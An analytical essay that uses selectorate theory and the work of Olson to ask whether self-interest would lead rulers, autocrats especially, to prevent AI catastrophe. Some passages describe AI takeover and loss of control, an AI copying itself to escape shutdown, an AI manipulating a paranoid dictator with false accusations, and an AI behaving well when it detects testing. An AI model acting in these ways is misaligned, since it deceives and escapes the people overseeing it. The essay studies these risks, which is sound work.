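# Would rulers prevent an AI catastrophe to save themselves?

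## What selectorate theory predicts, and why AI catastrophe might be an exception

Selectorate theory is a political science theory of how rulers stay in power and how that shapes the way they govern. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow gave it its standard form in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They wanted to explain why some leaders bring peace and prosperity and lose office, while others preside over corruption and misery and stay for decades. Their answer is that it depends on how many people a ruler has to keep satisfied.

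The selectorate is everyone with a formal or practical say in choosing the ruler, such as voters in a mass democracy, or party members or army officers in many autocracies. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose backing the ruler needs to stay in power. It may be tens of millions of voters, or a few hundred generals, officials and relatives. A ruler can reward this coalition with private goods, which are money, posts and privileges that only its members receive. Or he can provide public goods, such as honest courts or disease control, which reach everyone in the country. The theory's central prediction is that small-coalition rulers (most autocrats) neglect public goods, because paying their supporters directly is a cheaper way to stay in power. Large-coalition rulers (most elected leaders) have too many supporters to pay this way, so they rely more on public goods.

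Preventing an AI catastrophe is also a public good. "AI catastrophe" here means human extinction caused by AI, or a permanent loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and no human, including the ruler, can stop them. If the theory's central prediction holds, a small-coalition ruler should skimp on preventing one, just as he skimps on clean water. But while he can avoid drinking dirty water himself, an AI catastrophe would destroy him along with everyone else. The self-preservation argument is that rulers will therefore work to prevent one.

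### What it costs to keep supporters

Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give them $1 million each, but if he needs 10 million, he can give them only $100 each. Suppose the $1 billion could instead buy a public good worth $1,000 to every person in the country. A ruler who needs 1,000 supporters would pay them the cash, because they prefer $1 million to the public good, while a ruler who needs 10 million would provide the public good, because his supporters prefer it to $100. The break-even coalition is 1 million people, because $1 billion split among them comes to $1,000 each.

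The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the population. In a country of 50 million, the public good would be worth $50 billion, fifty times its cost, and the first ruler would still do better politically by handing out the cash. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern of an example in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), which presents a formal version of the model. That example has a budget of $1,000, a public good worth $20 per person, and coalitions of 10 and 100.

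Real rulers provide both public and private goods, and so does the ruler in the model. He spends on both until the last dollar spent on either is worth the same to a supporter. Raising every supporter's private benefit by one dollar costs him as many dollars as he has supporters, so private goods become more expensive as the coalition grows, and the mix shifts towards public goods.

How much the ruler has to spend in total depends on the competition. In each round of the model, the ruler and a challenger each propose a coalition and an allocation of goods, and the selectorate chooses between them. The winner gets the value of holding office plus whatever part of the budget he did not spend. Because the loser gets zero, a challenger will offer the entire budget, and the ruler has to match what that offer is worth to his own supporters.

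The ruler can match a challenger's offer cheaply because the challenger cannot credibly promise future rewards. Once in power, the challenger will rebuild the coalition from people he likes and trusts, and a supporter who defected to him has only a chance of being among them. In the model, that chance is the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. The sitting ruler has already chosen his people and will keep paying them. As a result, supporters whom a ruler could easily replace stay loyal for less, a pattern known as the loyalty norm.

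To see how much less, suppose that in the $1 billion example the 1,000 supporters come from a selectorate of 10 million, the ruler pays only in private goods, and each supporter values a payment next year at 90% of the same payment now. The challenger can offer each supporter $1 million once, after which a defector has a 1 in 10,000 chance of staying on the payroll. At that discount rate, a safe $100,000 a year, starting now, is also worth $1 million. The ruler can therefore hold his coalition for about $100,000 each, or $100 million in total, and keep $900 million. If the selectorate numbered only 2,000, a defector would have a 50% chance of staying on, and the ruler would have to pay each supporter about $182,000.

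This is why, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out, a ruler does best with a small coalition, universal suffrage and rigged elections. He then needs very few supporters and can replace them with almost anyone. Public goods don't give him the same advantage. A supporter whom a new ruler drops still enjoys the courts and the clean air, so he has little to fear from a change of ruler, and a ruler who relies mostly on public goods has to spend nearly everything he has. Small-coalition rulers keep the most money to use as they please. This matters for AI because a ruler could spend that money on his own safety without getting anyone's agreement.

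Robert Mugabe's career in Zimbabwe fits the theory well. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) describes how he ruined the economy yet kept the loyalty of the army and the elite, and held office for 37 years. The country's ruin had not threatened their income, but his death would, so they turned on him when his health declined and they feared that his wife would succeed him.

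### How well the theory has stood up

The 2003 book tested the theory against many outcomes, including civil liberties, literacy, life expectancy, corruption and war, and reported that larger coalitions were associated with better government on almost all of them. The weak point was measurement, because nobody can count the people a dictator depends on. The book instead used a proxy built from existing scores for political institutions. This proxy, which the book itself called crude, gave coalition size only five possible values and selectorate size only three.

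In "Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival," Clarke and Stone (2008) showed that this proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with standard measures of democracy. The tests may therefore have shown only that democracies govern better. The book tried to rule this out by controlling for democracy, but it used only the part of each country's democracy score that coalition and selectorate size did not predict. This credited coalition size with everything the two measures had in common. Clarke and Stone prove that this biases the estimate exactly as much as leaving democracy out.

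When the book's central tests were rerun with democracy properly included, 28 of the 70 coefficients for coalition size lost statistical significance, and another 5 changed sign while staying significant. The book's estimate that people live nearly 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest came out more than four times too large. The theory also predicts that larger coalitions force rulers to spend more, but the corrected estimate for government spending was in the opposite direction.

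Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, which accepted the statistical criticism and reported new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy other than coalition size. Coalition size had the predicted and significant effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of the 31 it explained more of the variation than those other elements did. Both sides agree that the original method was wrong, but they disagree about how much of the original finding holds up under a better one. Clarke and Stone deny that coalition size has been shown to be the reason democracies provide more public goods, but they do not deny that democracies provide more of them.

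*A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduced a better measure. It averages four features of a political system into a continuous score between 0 and 1: how independent the election monitors are, how independent opposition parties are, how hard it is to form or join a party, and whether power passes by inheritance or within the army or a single party. The new score generally did better than eight established measures of regime type on 30 measures of government policy, even among non-democracies alone. The result for non-democracies partly answers the earlier complaint, since a mere stand-in for "democracy" should explain little about differences between dictatorships.

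It still measures how open politics is. A closed one-party state should score near the bottom on all four components, which places it at the small-coalition end but doesn't show whether its ruler depends on 50 people or 5,000. These data therefore don't give the size of a real dictator's coalition to compare with the break-even figure of 1 million.

Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson raised a deeper version of this worry. *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (2013) considers the theory as an explanation of the communist regimes that outlasted the Soviet Union, including China's. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015) makes three objections to applying it to autocracies in general. First, without working rules for succession, it is doubtful that a selectorate and a winning coalition exist in the sense the model needs. Second, the measures of both are flawed, which undermines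 the book's findings on how long rulers survive. Third, the model's assumptions are so restrictive that older and looser uses of the selectorate idea told scholars more. Gallagher and Hanson call the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. A policy brief from V-Dem, whose expert surveys supply the four components of the new score, reviews a 2025 paper by Knutsen and colleagues which argues that the diversity of a regime's supporters, as well as the size of its coalition, matters for its survival.

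One of those restrictive assumptions, that the ruler's supporters are certain of keeping their places, affects how much a ruler has to spare. The men around Stalin and Saddam Hussein had no such certainty. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024), a working paper by a researcher outside the original group, drops the assumption. If supporters are as unsure of keeping their place under the present ruler as under a challenger, the challenger is no longer at a disadvantage, and the ruler has to match his offer in full. In the example above, the price of a supporter rises from $100,000 back to $1 million, and the $900 million reserve is gone. Zeilberger finds that such a ruler concedes more private and public goods, and that the effect fades as coalitions grow.

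The logic is sound, but only the direction of the result is reliable. In the paper's numerical example, the printed quantities cost more than the stated budget, and Zeilberger concedes that Stalin and Idi Amin, who purged constantly, provided few public goods. Most real rulers fall between the two extremes. Still, the paper lists Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign as an example of insecure membership, so we can't assume that every autocrat has a large unused reserve.

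As a starting point for thinking about AI catastrophe, selectorate theory predicts that rulers who answer to few people will, other things equal, spend less on what benefits everyone, though how much less is quite uncertain. The relevant tests concern goods such as schools, clinics and civil liberties, all of which a ruler and his friends can do without.

### When a ruler pays for public goods for his own sake

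Economists had already given a reason why a selfish ruler would provide some public goods without being forced to. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, discussed a villager in southern Italy who favoured monarchy because a king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes faulty wiring. Olson thought the comparison misleading, since an autocrat also extracts as much revenue as he can, but he agreed that such a ruler has a reason to make repairs. Unlike a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, a bandit who settles down and taxes the same people every year gains when they prosper. He therefore has a reason to keep order and provide other public goods that raise the income he taxes. Olson called this stake in the whole society an encompassing interest.

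How much the ruler spends on a public good depends on the size of his stake. If he collects one-third of any increase in national income, he gets one-third of the benefit of a public good and pays all of the cost. He will keep spending until an extra dollar raises national income by only three dollars. If the $1 billion programme raises national income by $4 billion, he collects $1.33 billion, so he goes ahead. If it would raise national income by only $2 billion, he would collect $667 million, so he refuses, although the country would have come out $1 billion ahead.

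Olson applied the same reasoning to democracies. A ruling majority collects taxes as the autocrat does, but its members also earn their living in the economy they tax. They lose more when it suffers, so they take less for themselves. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved this mathematically, and also that a majority which earns a large enough share of the country's income redistributes nothing to itself and provides the ideal level of public goods.

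This can overturn the result of the $1 billion example, where the budget was fixed and the ruler got nothing back from the public good. If the good instead raised taxable income by $50 billion and he took a third, he would gain almost $17 billion and would fund it however few supporters he had. Selectorate theory's prediction of neglect is strongest when little of the benefit returns to the ruler, or when it returns too late. Olson stressed the second condition. An autocrat who expects a short stay in power gains more by confiscating what he can than by waiting for the taxes. McGuire and Olson consider a ruler who faces no threat from rivals, but such threats are central to selectorate theory. A ruler with an encompassing interest in his country's future may still have to spend this year's money on keeping his generals loyal.

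A ruler has the most encompassing interest possible in preventing a catastrophe that spares nobody. He would lose his life, or else control over everything he rules, along with the money he held back from his supporters. This is true even if he expects to leave office next year. He then has little reason to make investments that will only benefit his successor, but if AI kills everyone in five years, it will kill him in retirement. The villager's comparison of a ruler to the owner of a house with bad wiring fits this danger better than it fits taxation, because a house fire can kill the owner too.

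Even so, the ruler counts only his own loss. A $1 billion programme that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth buying for anyone who values what he stands to lose at more than $100 billion. A country of 50 million people who each value their lives at $1 million stands to lose $50 trillion, and should be willing to pay up to $500 billion for the same programme. The ruler may value himself very highly, but nothing in the argument makes him weigh the other 50 million, so he may stop at precautions that are enough for him and far too few for them. Like Olson's one-third share, his own stake gives him a reason to protect the population, but it can be too small to make him do enough.

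Self-interest can also lead a ruler to oppose particular public goods. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, adds the threat of revolution to the selectorate model. Free assembly and free information benefit everybody, but they also help opponents organise, so a ruler under threat may suppress them. If preventing an AI catastrophe involved open reporting by engineers or independent inspectors, the same ruler would have survival motives both for allowing them and for shutting them down.

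### The self-preservation argument, premise by premise

Rulers do act on dangers that have not yet struck. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated each leader's yearly risk of revolution and coup from things such as his health, his time in office and the state of the economy, then tested whether those risks predicted changes in the size of his coalition. The estimated risks predicted these changes at least as well as actual revolutions and coups did. On their account, leaders who fear the masses widen the coalition, leaders who fear their own elite shrink it by purging, and many revolts and coups never happen because the ruler moved first. This is encouraging, because rulers would have to act before an AI catastrophe and could not respond after one. But the evidence concerns dangers that every ruler has seen destroy other rulers, and no ruler has yet seen an AI system do that.

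For self-preservation to make a ruler prevent an AI catastrophe, five things have to be true.

1. The catastrophe would reach the ruler. If he could expect to survive a disaster with his power intact, it would be one more public misfortune, and the theory says what small-coalition rulers do about those. The next section sorts the kinds of AI catastrophe by whether they would reach him.

2. He believes that it would. A danger he has not heard of, or takes for a foreign trick, cannot move him. The section on whether the ruler would learn of the danger tests this premise, and the later section on Chinese and American leaders adds what they have said about the danger.

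3. Preventing it is worth more to him than other uses of the money. The formal model gives no help here, because it scores every loss of power as zero, whether the ruler falls in a coup or dies along with the whole human race. A dollar spent on AI safety has to compete with a dollar spent on staying ahead of ordinary removal: a coup, a revolt, an election, a lost war or an illness. It also has to compete with whatever AI promises him. Two sections test this, one on how AI risk compares with the ruler's other dangers and one on how much risk he would accept for what AI offers.

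4. His own action lowers the risk. A ruler whose country builds no advanced AI, or whose restraint only lets a foreign rival go first, could believe everything so far and still see no point in paying. The section on rival states takes this up. So does the section on learning of the danger, because a ruler may also have to let other people act on his behalf.

5. What protects him protects everyone. The argument promises a benefit to the public only because the ruler cannot buy safety for himself alone. If he can, say by finding a refuge or by making sure that the machines answer to him personally, his safety becomes a private good again. The next section asks when a private escape would work, and the history of nuclear weapons shows what rulers did when they faced a comparable choice.

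All five premises have to hold. A ruler who is well informed, badly frightened and free to act will still do nothing for the public if he trusts his bunker to save him. The premises are also consistent with his supporters being afraid, since they would die in the catastrophe too. Their fear of death could make precaution an easy way to please them.

An AI catastrophe would kill a president or a prime minister as surely as a dictator, so the argument gives elected leaders the same motive, in addition to whatever their voters demand. The question is whether self-preservation narrows the gap the theory predicts between democracies and autocracies. Suppose voters would reward an elected leader for spending up to $5 billion on precautions, a dictator's supporters would not reward him for spending anything, and each leader spends whatever his stronger motive justifies. Without self-preservation,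 the elected leader spends $5 billion and the dictator spends nothing. If fear for his own life would lead each leader to spend $2 billion, the dictator spends $2 billion and the gap shrinks to $3 billion. If it would lead each to spend $8 billion, both do, and the gap closes. If voters don't care about AI, there is no gap even without self-preservation.

Other differences between the two kinds of regime could make a small-coalition ruler more or less able to prevent a catastrophe. He usually has a larger reserve to draw on and fewer people to persuade. He is also more likely than an elected leader to be in power when the danger arrives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues put the average tenure of autocrats at about twice that of democratic leaders, and an autocrat who survives his first few years often stays until old age or illness removes him. But small coalitions neglect public goods such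 as a free press and open government, through which a ruler might learn bad news about AI.

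## Which AI catastrophes would reach the ruler

To see whether the self-preservation argument covers a danger, we can ask whether the danger would kill the ruler or remove him from power, and whether he could buy protection for only himself and his supporters. If he could, his safety would be a private good and the argument would fail.

The table covers six dangers. The last two usually fall short of an AI catastrophe in the sense used here, because humanity survives and some humans remain in charge. A ruler deciding what to do about AI will still consider those two dangers.

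| Danger | Would it kill him? | Would it remove him from power? | Could he protect only himself and his supporters? | Does self-preservation lead him to protect everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sudden loss of control | Possibly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Slow transfer of decisions to AI | Unlikely | Eventually, but perhaps after his time | For a while, by keeping the army and senior appointments in human hands | Weakly |
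| An AI directs a ruler who keeps his title | Not while he is useful | Yes, in all but name | Partly, by checking what it tells him | Only if he notices |
| AI-assisted pandemic or infrastructure collapse | Possibly, though a shelter helps | Possibly, through unrest or the breakdown of the state | Largely | Mostly not |
| Enemies at home or abroad use AI against him | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, by acquiring AI of his own | No, and it may make him less careful |

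### Extinction and sudden loss of control

Extinction is the simplest case, because it would include the ruler. A shelter would save him only if the catastrophe left a world he could live in. If he relied on one against a hostile AI, he would also be assuming that the AI couldn't find it or wouldn't look for it.

A sudden loss of control might leave the ruler alive. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three things that could happen to people if AI systems seized power. Under domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over what people do. Under incapacitation, people can no longer build decent lives, for instance because they can't get food and shelter. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops, which for Bales includes any influence a single dictator might have had.

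A ruler with well-stocked palaces may hope to avoid incapacitation, but he has no way to avoid disenfranchisement. He would lose more by it than anyone else in the country, because he would lose everything he had schemed for. Most of a dictator's subjects already have little say over the future, so they might see only a change of ruler.

Bales doubts that AI systems will seek power without limit, and he points out that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, which there are only speculative reasons to expect. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to question whether a powerful AI would act against human welfare at all. These are reasons to think a takeover is less likely, but they don't show that the ruler would be safe if one happened.

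### Would a superintelligence absorb its owner's power?

A ruler might accept that AI could escape other people's control and still expect to control his own. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, argues against that confidence in *Control Inversion* (2025). The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Aguirre writes that as AI becomes more general and more autonomous, it will act less like a tool that gives power to whoever holds it and will "more and more absorb power" instead. If so, a ruler who races to build superintelligence to dominate his rivals will end up with less power than he started with.

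Aguirre sets five conditions for meaningful human control of an AI system. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why control would fail. First, control is a contest, and the system would be faster and better at strategy than the people trying to control it. Second, even a system that shared its owner's aims would think too quickly and deeply for the owner's supervision to mean much. Third, competition between developers encourages them to hand over decisions to AI and cut back on safeguards.

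Suppose a ruler meets his AI once a week and it works 50 times as fast as his human staff. Between meetings, it does almost a year of staff work. He can read a summary, but the AI wrote it. He can order the AI to slow down, but he built it to be faster than his rivals' systems. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people who nominally have control but can't exercise it have lost it.

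Aguirre's conditions are stricter than the ones rulers meet now. No president understands everything his army does or can rewrite a general's goals. Presidents stay in charge because they can overrule or dismiss generals. A ruler's control over an AI would likewise depend mostly on the power to override it and shut it down. Aguirre's case is strongest for an AI that could foresee an attempt to switch it off and copy itself elsewhere first, and much weaker for one that runs in a few data centres guarded by the ruler's soldiers.

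If Aguirre is right, the ruler's own experience will also mislead him. Each system short of superintelligence would make him more powerful, as a tool does. He would therefore see years of evidence that AI strengthens its owner before he built a superintelligence, which would not strengthen him.

### When decisions pass to AI slowly

A government could also lose control gradually. Suppose that every year it hands AI systems 3% of the decisions that people still make. People would make about 74% of the original decisions after ten years, and about 40% after thirty. A ruler who left office after ten years would never have felt that he was losing control. Each step would probably have helped him, by making the tax office more efficient or the police better informed.

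In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Scott Veitch, a legal scholar in Hong Kong, argues that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable to autonomous AI as democracies are. He thinks it is becoming a form of power that law cannot hold to account, and that governments are building it into their basic functions. He compares it to a market crash or to pollution drifting over a border, which even the strongest state cannot keep out.

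An autocrat can close a data centre without legal permission, so weak laws matter less to him than to a democratic government. But once the AI runs the payroll of the police and the army, he could lose their loyalty by shutting it down. He would then have to choose between the risk of losing control in the distant future and the risk of a coup within the month.

A ruler can partly protect himself by keeping his bodyguard, senior appointments and command of the army in human hands while AI takes over everything else. That might keep him secure for the rest of his life. It would do little for later rulers, or for citizens whose courts, schools and jobs AI had taken over. Self-preservation gives him some reason to slow the process, but only a weak one if he is old and the process takes decades.

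### Harari's suspicious autocrat

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that an AI could take power by winning a ruler's trust, and that autocrats are the easiest target. In *Nexus* (2024), he writes that the simplest route would be "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius." In a dictatorship, an AI would need to manipulate only one man, while an AI that had won over an elected president would still face a legislature, courts and a free press.

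The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew from Rome in AD 26 and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what news reached him. Sejanus used this position to destroy his rivals. Harari imagines a modern dictator whose surveillance system wakes him at night with a warning that his defence minister is about to kill him and a request for permission to strike first. The dictator dies if he refuses and the warning is true, but if he agrees every time, the system determines who serves in his government.

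Even an honest AI system could accuse more loyal ministers than plotters. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 ministers are plotting against their ruler, and that the system catches 90% of plotters but also accuses 5% of loyal ministers. It would accuse 18 plotters and 49 loyal ministers, so almost three-quarters of the accused would be innocent. The ruler might remove all 67 anyway, because he can replace loyal ministers but might not survive a plot. If the system added a few false accusations for purposes of its own, he would find it very hard to tell them from its honest mistakes.

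Harari considers this kind of takeover far more likely than a robot rebellion, and says the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm from the people at the top. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future*, a review of *Nexus*, highlights the related point that a surveillance system strong enough to make resistance impossible would also be strong enough to act against the autocrat himself.

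An AI that wanted to rule through a dictator might not succeed by manipulating him alone, because he depends on generals and officials to carry out his orders. If it persuaded him to purge them, those who remained would have good reason to remove him before they were purged too, as Mugabe's elite removed him when they feared his wife would succeed him. The AI would have to keep his winning coalition content or set its members against one another. That is harder than deceiving one man, though a few hundred insiders are still an easier target than an electorate, a legislature and a press. Elected leaders also hold some powers alone, and an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

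Some past rulers kept their titles while taking orders from others. After Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, Atahualpa kept issuing commands from captivity, and his subjects obeyed by delivering a huge ransom in gold and silver. The Spaniards executed him the next year. Atahualpa knew he was a prisoner, but a ruler under an AI's influence might believe he had never been stronger, because his information would seem better and his rivals would keep losing power. The danger Harari describes would certainly reach the ruler, but the manipulation would depend on his not recognising it, and he would fear it only if he did.

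### Rulers already manage dangerous subordinates

Autocrats have always relied on people who could kill them, and over time they have learned to manage the danger. They divide the armed forces so that one unit watches another, move commanders before they build a following, and have several intelligence agencies report separately. Tiberius survived his reliance on Sejanus. According to the historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia warned him by letter, and in AD 31 he had Sejanus arrested and executed.

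A ruler with this experience might well think an AI is easier to control than a general. It has no clan or soldiers. He can read its records, test it thousands of times before he relies on it, and switch it off without starting a civil war. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), Harari himself told readers to fear AI because it would probably always obey its masters and never rebel. He meant this as a warning to citizens, but a dictator would see such obedience as a reason to use AI.

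Some of the old methods should carry over. A ruler could have several AI systems check one another, just as he has several intelligence agencies. Antonia's letter saved Tiberius because it came through a channel that Sejanus didn't control, and a second AI system might give a ruler a channel that the first doesn't control. But if both systems came from the same developer, or learned from the same data, they could share the same faults.

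Other methods depend on human weaknesses. A general hesitates to plot because he might die, and because a new ruler might drop him from the coalition. An AI may have neither fear, and it may be able to run in several places at once. Testing is also limited, because an AI that can detect a test may behave well during it, as courtiers do when they know they are being watched. A ruler's confidence may be reasonable for systems he can inspect and switch off, but his experience with generals is poor evidence that he could control a much cleverer AI.

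### Disasters that a ruler can survive

AI could cause a disaster without escaping human control. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to build. An obedient AI could help a terrorist design a virus or disable a power grid. Nielsen adds that many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find rogue AI implausible. A ruler who made the same mistake would think only about attacks and accidents, from which he can often protect himself privately.

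Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill one in five unprotected people. An unprotected ruler would then have a 2% chance of dying in it. A $1 billion public programme would halve the chance of the pandemic, reducing his risk to 1%. But for $100 million, he could build a sealed residence with its own doctors, which would cut his chance of dying if the pandemic happened from 20% to 1%. His overall risk would fall to 0.1%, and the public programme would then lower it only to 0.05%. Once he has the residence, the programme reduces his risk by only one-twentieth as much as it would have without it, but everyone outside still benefits from the programme as much as before.

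If the danger were extinction, the residence would not protect the ruler. A programme that lowered the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% would lower his own risk by five percentage points, however much he had spent on protecting himself.

A shelter protects a ruler's life better than it protects his power. His supporters will want places for themselves and their families, and all of them will need guards, cooks and engineers. If the economy outside collapses, his money will no longer buy loyalty, and the men who hold the weapons and the food will have no obvious need for him. He also loses the taxpayers he lives on, so he has the same kind of stake in their survival as Olson's settled bandit. These are reasons to care about a disaster he expects to survive, but they weaken as the disaster gets smaller, because he can lose many people before he loses the state. A later section describes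 what rulers did with the shelters their governments built against nuclear war.

The Covid-19 pandemic showed how far a ruler could separate his own safety from the public's. Vladimir Putin required many of the people who met him face to face to quarantine first, often for two weeks. A tunnel installed at his residence outside Moscow sprayed visitors with disinfectant. When Emmanuel Macron came to the Kremlin in February 2022 and declined to take a Russian Covid test, Putin talked to him across a table about six metres long. Ordinary Russians had much less protection. In May 2020, Putin ended the nationwide shutdown on a day when the country recorded more than 10,000 new cases. The World Health Organization later estimated that Russia had about a million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, but Putin remained in office.

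Some autocrats protected the public as well as themselves during Covid-19. Putin's government developed a vaccine and offered it for free. Xi Jinping stayed inside China from January 2020 until September 2022, but he also kept the whole country under some of the world's strictest controls for nearly three years, at enormous cost. Elected leaders had privileges too. When Donald Trump caught the virus in October 2020, his doctors gave him an antibody treatment that regulators had not yet authorised for the public. The pandemic shows that a ruler can make himself much safer than his people when distance and money can reduce the danger.

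### What natural disasters do to rulers

A smaller AI disaster that didn't kill the ruler might still remove him from office. The best available evidence on this comes from natural disasters. In *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013) examined whether disasters shorten leaders' time in office. They used selectorate theory to predict that many deaths would endanger an elected leader, since deaths suggest that he failed to provide a public good. They also predicted that an autocrat's supporters would care little about the deaths, but that the disaster itself would endanger him by bringing angry people together.

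They combined an international database of disasters with records of when leaders took and left office. The database counts an event as a disaster if, for example, it killed at least ten people or affected at least 100. Their analysis of political survival covered 1,111 leaders from 1961 to 2004 and allowed for each leader's age and his country's population, income and growth. They measured coalition size from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest) and estimated how disasters and deaths changed a leader's risk of removal at any point in his tenure.

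Five disasters in a year raised that risk by about 20% for an autocrat at the bottom of the scale. Five disasters without deaths lowered it by about 7% for a democratic leader at the top, perhaps because he could hand out relief and look competent. But if 10,000 people died, the democratic leader's risk nearly doubled, while the autocrat's hardly changed.

These percentages come from a model in which each disaster multiplies the risk by a fixed factor. In the main estimate, that factor is e^0.0386 for the smallest coalitions, so five disasters multiply an autocrat's risk by e^0.193, or 1.21. For the largest coalitions, the factor is e^−0.0145, so five disasters multiply the risk by 0.93. The model uses the natural logarithm of deaths, with an exponent of about 0.072 per unit for democracies. The logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so 10,000 deaths multiply the risk in democracies by 1.94.

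The result for 10,000 deaths is the least secure. Disasters on that scale occurred in only about 0.2% of the yearly records for democracies, so the estimate depends heavily on what happened after smaller ones. The study also used the crude measure of coalition size that Clarke and Stone criticised, although a standard democracy score gave similar results.

The explanation for the autocrats' losses is just as relevant to AI. In the most autocratic countries, each additional disaster raised anti-government protest by about 2%. Quiroz Flores and Smith think this happens because disasters crowd survivors into camps, where they can organise, and weaken the forces that would normally stop them. After Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the military junta kept survivors out of the larger towns and, within a week, began to drive them out of camps, schools and monasteries. The junta did this to protect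 itself, and the survivors would have been safer if it had felt secure.

An AI-caused blackout or food shortage in a capital city could threaten an autocrat in the same way, so he has some reason to prevent one. But he could also respond by adding police, tightening censorship and keeping the capital supplied while the provinces go without. Deaths from such a disaster would put far more pressure on an elected leader than on an autocrat. But an elected leader might still spend too little on prevention, because voters notice relief after a disaster more readily than they notice that a disaster was prevented.

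Sea-level monitoring provides better evidence for the self-preservation argument. In *Protecting People from Natural Disasters*, Quiroz Flores (2018) compared how many sea-level stations countries had installed. These instruments help to warn of dangers such as tsunamis. Leaders with large coalitions installed more of them, as selectorate theory predicts. But where the national capital was close to the coast, all kinds of leaders, including autocrats, installed more. A tsunami that reached the capital could harm the ruler's own supporters, and a warning system that protected them also protected their neighbours.

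This comes close to a direct test of whether shared danger makes small-coalition rulers provide public goods, and the result is encouraging. But a warning station is a small investment, and a country with a coastal capital may have other reasons to watch the sea, such as a busy port. Stations that protect the capital might also do nothing for a fishing village 500 miles away, whereas preventing human extinction would protect people wherever they live.

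### AI in the hands of the ruler's enemies

Most rulers probably find an enemy with better AI the easiest AI danger to imagine. A general or a spy chief could use it to organise a coup, protesters could use it to evade the police, and a foreign government could use it to win a war. Mowshowitz mentions advanced drone swarms and decisive cyber weapons as possibilities, and expects that sufficiently strong AI could upend nuclear deterrence. The Chinese state's concern with political security, covered in a later section, is largely about enemies of this kind.

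An enemy's AI threatens the ruler's survival, but fear pushes him toward the wrong response. The obvious defence is to build more powerful AI himself, keep sole control of it, and stop anyone else in the country from having it. These measures protect the ruler himself, but some could raise the risk of an AI catastrophe, because he would be building systems quickly and secretly, with few people able to object.

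Self-preservation therefore gives a ruler a strong reason to protect everyone from extinction and from sudden loss of control. It gives him a weaker reason to resist a slow transfer of decisions to AI, and a reason to resist manipulation only if he can see it happening. He can do much to protect himself from pandemics, blackouts and armed enemies while leaving the public exposed. So a ruler who calls AI dangerous will not necessarily protect anyone else, and his precautions are better evidence of what he fears than his statements are. Limiting the most powerful systems under his own command would suggest that he fears losing control of them. If he instead spends money on shelters, surveillance and an AI that answers to him personally, he is mainly afraid of other people.

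## How AI risk compares with the ruler's other dangers

A ruler who believes that AI could destroy him may still prefer to spend his money on guarding against the ordinary ways of losing power. His choice depends partly on which use of the money benefits him more.

### The choice between safety and supporters

Let V be the value the ruler puts on staying in power, and D the value he puts on his life after ordinary removal. Let q be the yearly chance of ordinary removal and c the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, which would leave him with nothing. His prospects are then

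(1 − c)[(1 − q)V + qD]

The part in square brackets is the value the ruler can expect if there is no catastrophe, in which case he probably keeps power but may have to live without it. We multiply it by 1 − c, the probability that there is no catastrophe.

Now suppose he has a sum of money that would lower c by b if he spent it on AI safety, or lower q by a if he spent it on his supporters. Spending on safety improves his prospects by b[(1 − q)V + qD], because he becomes more likely to enjoy whatever the year would otherwise bring. Spending on supporters improves them by a(1 − c)(V − D), because removal costs him only the difference between power and life after it. He therefore buys safety when

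b[(1 − q)V + qD] > a(1 − c)(V − D)

As an invented example, suppose he values staying in power at $10 billion. His chance of removal is 8% a year and the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The money would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points or the chance of removal by 1 point. If removal means death, D is zero, so spending the money on safety is worth 0.001 × 0.92 × $10 billion, or $9.2 million, to him. Spending it on supporters is worth 0.01 × 0.99 × $10 billion, or $99 million, about 11 times as much.

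If he could retire safely to a life worth $8 billion to him, removal would cost him only $2 billion. Paying supporters would then be worth $19.8 million and safety would be worth $9.8 million, so the ratio would fall to about 2.

Spending on safety is the better choice if the ruler is already very secure. Suppose his generals are so loyal that spending the same money on them would lower his chance of removal by only 0.05 points. Even if removal meant death, paying them more would be worth about $5 million to him, compared with $9.2 million for safety. The ruler in the first section who could hold his coalition for $100 million and keep $900 million is in this position. He has already bought the loyalty he needs, so he can spend additional money on something else.

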